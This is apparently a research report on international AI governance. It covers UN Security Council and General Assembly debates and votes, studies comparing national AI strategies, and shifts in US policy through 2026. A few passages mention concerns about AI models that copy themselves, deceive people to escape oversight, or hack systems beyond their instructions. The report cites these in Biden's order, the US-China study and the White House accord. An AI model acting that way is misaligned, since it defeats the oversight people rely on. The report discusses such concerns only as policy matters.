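The Security Council has fifteen members, of which five (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) are permanent and can veto its decisions. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At the first, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first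 meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that at another debate, held by South Korea in September 2025, members shared worries about military misuse and inequality but disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country.

France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, invited the people building the technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Yoshua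 Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, as telling members that the dangers were "real and imminent".

The governments' replies in the table come from three accounts: Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026), The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), written for Xinhua.

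| State | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| France | Common rules made within the UN, stronger monitoring and a global mechanism for governing AI. Capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to assess and control the risks. |
| United Kingdom | Openness from companies, better protection against AI accidents, and a single set of global standards, to be pursued through the G20. |
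| China | Equal weight for development and safety, more open-source cooperation, and public oversight of companies. |
| Russia | Human control over AI, with each state deciding the controls for itself, and talks between governments based on consensus. |
| United States | No pause in development and no new global governance structure. Allies should share in the benefits. |
| Liberia | Collective defences before a disaster happens, with neither too much regulation nor too little. |

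No permanent member denied that AI brings risks, but The News International probably overstated the consensus when it concluded that company representatives and diplomats "mostly agreed on the level of the danger". The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies, saying "We cannot ignore them because they are right". But Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said only that worries about control were no reason to pause, and Trump had ridiculed the gravest warnings the day before. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony", which is a fear about American power as much as about AI.

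Russia and the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration all called for "human control" of AI, but they disagreed on how to ensure it. The declaration's backers asked for binding measures across borders, while Russia's representative wanted each state to choose its own. China's position is less clear. It supported shared governance and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", yet it had not endorsed the European-led call for binding measures. It may have disliked the measures or the sponsors, or may prefer rules that it helps to write.

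### Resolutions that nobody opposed

The General Assembly often adopts a resolution without a vote, which means that no state objected strongly enough to ask for one. States can also co-sponsor a resolution to show their support. Because Assembly resolutions on AI are non-binding recommendations, a government gives up little by agreeing to one, and a government that insists on voting against one is deliberately signalling its disagreement.

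In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, without a vote. The United States drafted the resolution, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. It also passed without a vote, and its more than 140 co-sponsors included the United States.

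The United States and China had each co-sponsored the other's resolution within four months. Both resolutions left out military uses, and neither limited what a company or state may build. The United States could accept more training for developing countries, and China could accept trustworthy AI, without changing anything at home. The resolutions show that both governments wanted to be seen leading on AI and that neither thought it worthwhile to obstruct the other.

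In September 2024, member states committed in the Global Digital Compact to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, again without a vote, although the Trump administration was in office. Their design helps to explain why nobody objected. The panel would assess evidence without telling governments what to do. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format" in which participants exchange experience and do not draft treaties. It meets for two days a year, and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget.

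Opposition to the panel came in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had proposed as members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Russia and China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia. The remaining 72 member states did not vote, for reasons that could range from doubts about the panel to simple absence.

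The Americans had some reason to take the panel seriously, even though it could only advise governments. Seven months later, Guterres opened the General Debate with the panel's new brief in hand. The brief gave governments' critics a common source to cite. Borenstein reported that it warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

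Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on 6 July by calling for a global system to govern AI. According to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026), he also urged the major companies to disclose the full environmental footprint of their systems and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

Camelli and de Mooij had warned that the meeting must not become two days of scripted national statements. They wanted it to start work on a roadmap that governments could negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. The format in Geneva did not allow governments to do this. The second day included a long plenary of ministerial statements, where Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that AI would develop "perhaps faster than any of us realize" and that international cooperation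 was essential.

The most tangible product of that afternoon was an enlarged online catalogue of what UN agencies already do with AI. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the session, the catalogue covers more than 1,000 initiatives and has new pages on training and fellowships. A UNESCO official told delegates that only 87 initiatives involved more than one UN body. The training list is a real result for governments mainly worried about access, but the Dialogue had so far given governments that want common tests of frontier models only a forum to ask for them.

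### Votes on military AI and nuclear command

States vote more often and are more divided in the First Committee, where all 193 members consider disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly. The table shows the committee's votes alongside the Assembly's decisions on civilian AI.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Who opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe AI for development (US-led) | No vote | – | – | Nobody |
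| July 2024 | Building AI capacity (China-led) | No vote | – | – | Nobody |
| November 2024 | Autonomous weapons (First Committee) | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2024 | AI in the military domain (First Committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| August 2025 | Creating the panel and the Dialogue | No vote | – | – | Nobody |
| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons (First Committee) | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
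| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command (First Committee) | 115 | 8 | 44 | The United States and Russia among others |
| February 2026 | Appointing the panel's members | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |

Resolutions that make no specific requests tend to pass without a vote, and opposition grows as they come closer to limiting what states do. The nuclear resolution had the most opponents and by far the most abstentions. Its sponsors wanted nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of command systems that use AI, and states guard these systems more closely than any other part of their defences.

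The rule has exceptions. The resolution that created two new bodies passed without a vote, so states do not oppose a new institution if it looks weak enough. Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 text on military AI, although it was general and mainly affirmed that international law applies and invited states to give their views. The subject evidently matters as well as the wording. Russia has long preferred to keep discussion of autonomous weapons in a separate forum in Geneva that works by consensus, where a single state can block a result.

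Because the Assembly votes on some subjects every year, votes can also show a change of position more clearly than speeches do. The United States supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and opposed its successor in 2025, after Trump had returned to office. Differences in wording between the two texts may partly explain the change, but almost every other supporter continued to vote in favour, which suggests that a shift in US policy explains more of it.

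A government can vote against a resolution without rejecting the idea in it. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. A year later, the United States voted against a resolution based on that principle. A government can keep to a restraint it announced itself but refuse the same restraint when other states write the terms, particularly if it suspects that they will later ask how it is complying.

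## Studies that compare national policy documents

A national AI strategy can run to dozens of pages, so a government can discuss AI in far more detail there than in a speech at the UN. Several research teams have compared these strategies, along with regulations, technical standards and company papers. They found that governments use very similar language about AI's benefits and ethics. They found less agreement about severe dangers, partly because most teams had no category for such dangers.

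### How researchers code policy texts

To compare many documents, researchers first choose a set of texts, called a corpus. They then write a list of themes, called a codebook, and people or AI models mark the passages that match each theme. Researchers may count how many documents contain a theme, grade how fully each document covers it, or judge how closely two countries' passages resemble each other.

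Each of these choices affects the result. If a codebook has no entry for loss of control, the study cannot find agreement about it. Coders may also differ over whether a passage fits a theme. Researchers often check for this by having two people code the same texts separately, then calculating a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

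If two coders each find "ethics" in 92 percent of strategies, they would agree about roughly 85 percent of the documents by chance alone (0.92² + 0.08²). If they actually agree about 90 percent, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.32. When nearly every government mentions a theme, high raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that the coders understand it in the same way.

### The United States and China in 2024

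*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares documents from the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. It draws on 14 American and 30 Chinese documents collected in April 2024, including government orders, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and extracted 430 quotations, 189 American and 241 Chinese. The study leaves out international declarations because it focuses on how each country describes its priorities at home. Its results can therefore help check whether those priorities match the Bletchley Declaration, which both governments had signed five months before the documents were collected.

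Siddiqui and colleagues adapted their codebook from the one used by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and described in *Introducing AGORA*. Their version had eight risks and 13 approaches to governance, and for each they graded how far the two countries overlapped. "Strong" meant most or all of the material showed a shared understanding, "moderate" meant some overlap with key differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

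| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New institutions and rules; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
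| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; input controls (limits on data or computing power); liability; pilot programmes |

The overlap was at least moderate for seven of the eight risks but for only eight of the 13 approaches, so the two countries were closer on the risks than on how to address them. The approaches with strong overlap, such as consulting experts and using AI to find software flaws, also require little of anyone and draw few objections. Some approaches with weak overlap could burden companies heavily. Liability can make a developer pay for harm, and input controls can prevent it from training a model.

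The weak grades are harder to interpret than the others because Siddiqui and colleagues explained only the strong and moderate grades in detail. They were looking for subjects that the two governments could usefully discuss. A weak grade may mean that only one country had a rule, or that both had rules with different purposes.

A moderate grade can also cover very different rules, such as those on registration. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. China required providers of services that could mobilise the public to file their algorithms with the internet regulator. The American rule depended on computation and the Chinese rule on social influence, so a company could easily fall under only one of them.

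### Biological and chemical weapons: one danger, two classifications

The single category "dangerous capabilities" contains all four of the dangers that governments usually mention. Siddiqui and colleagues gave it one moderate grade, but their discussion separates the four, and the results are far apart:

- On biological, chemical and similar weapons they found "quite strong overlap", although American documents mentioned them more often.
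- On cyberattack they found some common ground. A Chinese standard, for example, referred to AI writing malicious software.
- On persuasion they found limited recognition in China and widespread concern in the US. However, China has long regulated algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, so its government may have a similar worry under another name.
- On AI that copies itself or evades human control they found some Chinese concern and much more American discussion.

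The two countries were close on weapons and much further apart on loss of control, which the moderate grade alone does not show.

Even on weapons, China and the United States put the danger in different categories. In 2024 TC260, a Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards, included the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in a safety standard, but removed the passage from a later draft. CAICT, a research institute linked to China's industry ministry, tested models on more than 20 items. It placed one of them, hazardous chemicals, under "content security", among violations of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order instead treated the danger as the help AI gives someone making a weapon beyond what they could find on the internet. It also weighed this against AI's usefulness for defence.

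These classifications lead to different tests. If hazardous chemicals are forbidden content, a tester asks about them and checks whether the model refuses to answer. If the concern is the extra help a model gives, the tester compares what people can do with and without it. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, for instance by refusing to discuss a named poison but guiding someone through laboratory steps that look harmless. The US and Chinese governments could therefore both promise to "test for chemical weapons risk" and mean different tests.

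The gap may have narrowed since then. CAICT later renamed its category, using a term for bottom lines or red lines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the AI Frontiers project's observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks now share methods with American and British ones. This is evidence that the people who test models are converging, which can happen without any change in government policy.

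### Whose views the US-China study measured

The 430 quotations come from different kinds of author in the two countries. Federal executive bodies wrote 161 of the 189 American quotations (85 percent), and many of these come from Biden's order. Chinese state and party bodies wrote 82 of the 241 Chinese quotations (34 percent), while companies wrote 115 (48 percent). The study therefore largely compares the American government with Chinese companies.

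Siddiqui and colleagues defend their use of company papers by arguing that large companies help to write standards and often anticipate regulation. This is reasonable for a study of what the two countries could discuss, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the Chinese government thinks. For example, their Chinese evidence on robustness (a model's ability to cope with unusual conditions) is a white paper by the company Alibaba and another from industry, which do not show whether the government has considered the issue.

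Two of the researchers graded each case of overlap separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. This can catch careless mistakes, but the researchers did not calculate a reliability statistic such as kappa, and readers cannot tell how often the two disagreed at first or whether another pair would have given the same grades.

The American evidence is also out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis in June 2024, and Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. They acknowledge this and argue that American policy has been fairly continuous on technical standards, export controls and some diplomacy with China. But the United States mostly competes with China in these areas, and much of what they found on weapons, testing and reporting came from the order. Their results describe how similar the two countries were in the spring of 2024 and cannot show whether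 the countries were becoming more alike.

### What 74 national strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin covered many more countries in much less depth. They searched for national AI strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states and found that 95 had published one. They coded 74 strategies from 2017 to 2025, counting updated versions separately, and recorded only whether each theme was present in a strategy.

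The standard deviation for a theme scored this way is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of strategies that contain it. The last column of the table shows the result for Faveri and Bhasin's counts. A lower figure means the strategies are more alike.

| Theme | Strategies out of 74 | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% | 0.20 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% | 0.27 |
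| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% | 0.38 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% | 0.46 |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% | 0.40 |

Faveri and Bhasin describe the strategies as converging strongly on the wish to become an AI leader and diverging on national security. By standard deviation, however, the strategies are equally alike on both themes, because 59 mention the wish to lead and 59 leave out national security. Faveri and Bhasin use "convergence" to mean that a theme is common, which overlooks the similarity between governments that leave out the same theme.

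The most common themes concern opportunity. Governments want research, skilled workers and a lead over other countries, and this shared wish to lead puts them in competition. Ethical use is the only very common theme that might indicate shared worry, and plans to regulate are much rarer. Faveri and Bhasin counted mentions of privacy, transparency and trust as ethical use, and a government can support all three without thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe.

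The codebook has no entry for loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or cyberattack. The nearest entries are general ones for safety, security and "safety and ethical risks", and others for changes in society and the labour market. Faveri and Bhasin built the codebook from patterns they found in the strategies. The gap may therefore mean that few governments discussed severe dangers, or that the coders passed over scattered references that did not form a pattern, and the counts do not show which.

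Many of the strategies are also too old to be good evidence of governments' views on frontier AI. They published 51 of the 74 in 2022 or earlier, before the Bletchley summit and mostly before ChatGPT. Governments may also discuss security in other documents. Faveri and Bhasin point out that Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy refers to AI throughout, but their definition excludes it because it covers a single sector.

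### What English-only and yes-or-no coding misses

Faveri and Bhasin read only strategies in English. They write that this excluded 11 strategies, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as not in English, including those of Austria, Indonesia, Switzerland, Taiwan and six Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The results therefore lean towards countries that write in English or translate their strategies for foreign readers. A government courting investors may say more about opportunity in an English version than in a document meant for its own officials.

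Coding a theme as present or absent gives a passing mention the same score as a whole chapter and hides how a government connects one theme to another. For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (2026), Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler looked for emotion in 22 European strategies and observed three committees working on drafts over six months. They found that governments place fear beside hope to create urgency. Some of that fear was about falling behind, so fear in a strategy may be an argument for building AI faster. A yes-or-no code for "risk" would count it the same as a warning about losing control of AI.

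Bucher and colleagues studied how governments write but did not measure how readers respond. Their result still weakens the assumption that a government is being cautious when it mentions danger.

Faveri and Bhasin also acknowledge that their measure of change depends on how many strategies each year has. They added up the codes for each year, so 2019, with 18 strategies, has higher totals than 2017, with three. Percentages would not help much, because three strategies are so few that a theme may appear in all or none of them. The yearly groups also consist largely of different countries. If ethics is more common in the strategies of 2024 than in those of 2018, the early countries may have changed their minds, or the later ones may always have cared more about ethics.

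### Four clusters that do not match the great powers

Commentators often sort countries into an American model based on innovation, a European model based on regulation and a Chinese model led by the state. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers tested this idea on the latest national strategies of 56 countries, using a database of AI policies that they co-founded. They scored each strategy on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and grouped countries with similar profiles into four clusters, which the table describes.

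| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth, with climate and data | United States, Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Denmark, Ethiopia, Ireland, Italy, Sweden |
| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | China, Argentina, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Peru, Singapore |
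| Light treatment of all eight themes | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

EU members appear in all four clusters. India and Japan are in the same cluster as China, though neither is regarded as a follower of China. The three-model account is therefore a poor description of what governments emphasise in their strategies.

The clusters are much less informative about attitudes to danger, because none of the eight themes is safety or security. They could even be misleading, since Finland's strategy is in the cluster with little on ethics and regulation, yet Finland helped lead the September 2026 declaration on human control of AI. Countries in the same cluster may also have very different laws. Italy and Sweden must apply the EU's AI Act, while the United States has no equivalent.

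Antoine and Chalmers note that the position of the United States depends on which document researchers analyse. They used the Trump administration's 2025 action plan, which put the country in the growth cluster. The administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and narrower text, would have put it elsewhere. They consider this part of their argument, because governments write policy documents for particular purposes at particular moments. A country can therefore appear to change its priorities because researchers used a different document.

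### How 86 countries frame AI

Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* covers more countries and languages. The corpus contains all available national strategies from 86 countries, published between 2017 and 2026. Zhumadilov follows the media scholar Robert Entman, who defined a frame as a combination of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. An AI model extracts the frames in each text, and people check the results.

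Two invented examples show the difference this makes. One government might write that its citizens' data sits on foreign servers (problem) because a few companies own the infrastructure (cause), that this is unfair (judgement), and that the country should build its own data centres (remedy). Another might write that companies are releasing models they do not understand because they are racing each other, that this is reckless, and that a regulator should test the models before release. A study that coded only for "risk" would record both governments as worried about AI, but would miss that the first wants more AI development under its own control and the second wants to slow development down.

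Zhumadilov's preliminary results suggest that most governments combine several frames. Building capacity is the most common emphasis, while frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreigners are concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers. This matches the UN speeches, in which many governments with little computing power talked mainly about access.

### Where the studies agree

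The table compares the main studies. Only Siddiqui and colleagues had a category for severe dangers, and they studied only two countries.

| Study | Texts | Method | Category for severe danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | 44 US and Chinese documents | People graded the overlap | Yes, "dangerous capabilities" |
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 strategies in English | Present or absent | No |
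| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 countries' latest strategies | Scores on eight themes | No |
| Zhumadilov | Strategies from 86 countries | AI model extracts frames, people check | None fixed in advance |

The studies repeatedly find that governments write about national capacity more consistently than about anything else, and that they share concerns more often than solutions. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, reached similar conclusions from a close reading of strategies from 25 countries. All the governments dealt with workforce training, data and the environmental effects of large models, but they had "crafted different sets of solutions". The prevailing approach was to promote innovation with help from the state. The studies are not fully independent, because most of them cover many of the same strategies. But the US-China comparison, which used different documents and a different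 method, also found more overlap on risks than on measures.

### Where the choice of documents drives the answer

The studies disagree most about the United States and China. An earlier analysis, *The quest for national AI success across the globe*, described the West, led by the US, as "largely focused on the dangers of AI" and China as focused almost entirely on research and development. Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap between the US and China on almost every risk. Antoine and Chalmers put the US in the growth cluster.

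Studies differ partly because they use different kinds of documents. Governments write strategies largely to promote AI and technical standards largely to prevent harm, so researchers will find ambition in China's strategy and concern about malicious software and hazardous chemicals in its safety standards. The date also matters, since a study of American policy under Biden will find more about danger than one that relies on Trump's action plan. Differences between two studies are therefore poor evidence that governments are converging or diverging over time unless the researchers used the same kinds of text.

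The result can also depend on the level of government studied. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* summarises research that found cities and regions in the US and China reaching similar answers to similar problems, despite the differences between their national governments. Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately excluded local policies.

The number of groups a study finds depends on its method. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, grouped countries by rating their strategies high, medium or low on six attributes. Richet and Tran, in *Policy and Regulation Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*, found three strategic orientations in 936 policies from 70 countries and regions, while Antoine and Chalmers found four clusters. Clustering always produces groups, so finding them does not show that countries belong to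 rival camps.

### What a better measure would need

To measure whether governments' views on severe dangers are converging, researchers would have to score the same countries at several fixed dates, using comparable documents each time. They would also need to code each danger separately, because a country might start expressing concern about AI-assisted weapons without changing its position on loss of control.

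A graded scale would be better than a yes-or-no code. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, has scored documents in the AGORA archive from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires clear and specific references and at least several sentences of description. But a government may describe a danger at length without committing to anything. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* (2026) uses a scale closer to the five steps of agreement: 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. One person scored 21 instruments on eight groups of risk by their own judgement, and gave 58 percent of the combinations of instrument and risk group a 0, 30 percent a 1, 10 percent a 2 and 2 percent a 3. The instruments include company frameworks, so the figures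 do not describe governments alone.

Researchers should also code the problems a government identifies separately from the measures it proposes. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, makes this separation. An AI model reads each speech in its original language, without being told the speaker's party, and can record both threat and opportunity in the same speech. A similar study of national policy documents could show whether two governments disagree because they see different dangers or because they prefer different remedies for the same danger.

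Researchers can use AI models to review thousands of documents in many languages, but the models make systematic mistakes. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the MIT team and its partners compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents before using one of the models to code more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text contains language about governance. The Initiative also acknowledges that the model misunderstood the category "governance failure", which had appeared to be among the most covered risks. Overstated coverage would exaggerate agreement between governments, because many policy documents use the same general vocabulary. The corpus is also mostly American, so it cannot yet support a comparison of countries.

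The standard deviation of a yes-or-no code can also rise while a rule is spreading. If adoption grows from 10 percent of countries to 50 percent, the standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.50. It starts to fall only after more than half the countries have adopted the rule. Most measures against severe AI danger are still rare, so researchers should report the share of countries that have adopted each one alongside the standard deviation. Otherwise they could mistake the early spread of a rule for divergence between governments.

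## How individual governments' statements have changed since 2023

The United States, China, the European Union, Britain and India have all spoken about frontier AI repeatedly since 2023, so their recent statements can be compared with their earlier ones. What they say about danger, about AI's transformative potential and about measures has not changed in the same way. None of the five has played down the potential, but their positions on danger and measures have moved in both directions, most sharply in the United States.

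The statements differ greatly in how much thought went into them. Officials from many departments work on an executive order for months, while President Trump once posted about AI six times in one day.

### The United States from Biden's order to the Action Plan

| Statement | Danger | Transformative potential | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattack, disinformation, models that evade human control | "Extraordinary potential" for good and harm | Developers must report on their largest models and share safety tests |
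| Trump's first orders, January 2025 | Ideological bias in AI systems | A source of American dominance | Rescinds Biden's order |
| Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025 | Heavy regulation, and authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda | A new industrial revolution | Opposes "excessive regulation" |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattack and weapons | An industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once | Government tests of frontier models, screening of DNA orders, fewer rules for companies |

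Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, but he did not deny the dangers it was meant to address. Vance came closer to denying them in Paris, where he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. On its own, his speech suggests that the US government had stopped recognising severe danger from AI.

The Action Plan is evidence against that reading. It says that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It assigns the testing of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. It also calls for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

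American recognition of the dangers of weapons and cyberattack survived the change of party, but recognition of manipulation and loss of control largely did not. The plan told the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. It acknowledged that developers do not fully understand how frontier models work and proposed research on controlling them, but mainly so that the armed forces and others could rely on AI where lives are at stake. It included nothing like Biden's concern that a model might deceive people to escape their oversight.

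### Hacking models and the change of tone in spring 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking ability. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought the release had moved the discussion of AI risk from "abstract, feel-good governance language" to specific weaknesses in computer systems.

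Treasury Secretary Bessent became the main American voice on the subject. David Sacks, an outspoken opponent of AI regulation, had moved from White House AI "czar" to an advisory role in March. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects Bessent's remarks from the weeks around Trump's visit to Beijing in May. He spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", probably meaning Mythos, and expected another jump from Google and OpenAI. He also disclosed the government was consulting both companies about when to release their models. A year earlier, Vance had presented government involvement mainly as a threat to the industry.

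Bessent described a narrow danger. He wanted to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", which covers terrorists and criminals but not models that act on their own or what governments might do with them. He also said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. Trump was vaguer, saying on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

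In June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, whose measures include voluntary work with companies to find and patch software flaws. He also signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum instructs agencies to adopt AI faster while making sure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable". Control here is a condition of military usefulness, so an official can insist on it without believing that AI could escape control altogether.

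### Trump's autumn: "hoax", accord and "guardrails"

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for slower development of AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that the next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. On 14 September he dismissed an AI takeover, the destruction of humanity "and all other things bad" as a "HOAX" in a post quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

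Trump's phrase "all other things bad" would include the cyberattacks and weapons that his own Action Plan had warned about. Yet in the same series of posts he said that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News notes that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. By taking credit for preventing harm from AI, Trump accepted that AI can do harm, so the posts are better evidence of whom he opposed than of what he believed about the technology.

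Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump recast a long debate in terms of hoaxes, conspiracies and traitors, as he does with his other quarrels, and that he had come to regard the AI boom as his own achievement. Trump also had more ordinary motives. Data centres were unpopular in a midterm election year, and RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) connects the growing alarm over AI with a fall in share prices.

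Trump softened the message quickly. Eight days later he conceded in his UN speech that superintelligence brings challenges, and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should establish:

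1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment.
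4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump signed the accord, which lists dangers of AI, fifteen days after calling those dangers a hoax. The item on unintended hacking touches on loss of control, since it concerns what models do without instructions. The accord is weaker on measures. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The people who drafted it wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

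On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also names as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump wanted the group to keep America ahead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", and to protect the interests of all Americans. He mentioned no particular danger. Choosing an intelligence chief may point to concern about security, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have.

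In early November, days after the midterm elections, CBS asked Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. He said that the risks were manageable and that he would be open to working with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided that regulation did not leave the country in "a deep second position". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he believed China had no such restrictions. This belief, which Trump used as a reason for caution about American rules, is wrong. Chinese providers must, for example, file some of their algorithms with the internet regulator.

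News reports differ on the wording of his last major statement of the autumn, made to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying "any form of globalist regulation". If Trump said "robust", he was ruling out strong rules at home and taking back much of what he had told CBS. If he said "globalist", he was repeating his objection to international control, which is compatible with American guardrails. The second version is plausible because he had used "globalist" at the UN in September, so a claim that he reversed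 himself in November shouldn't rest on the word "robust" alone.

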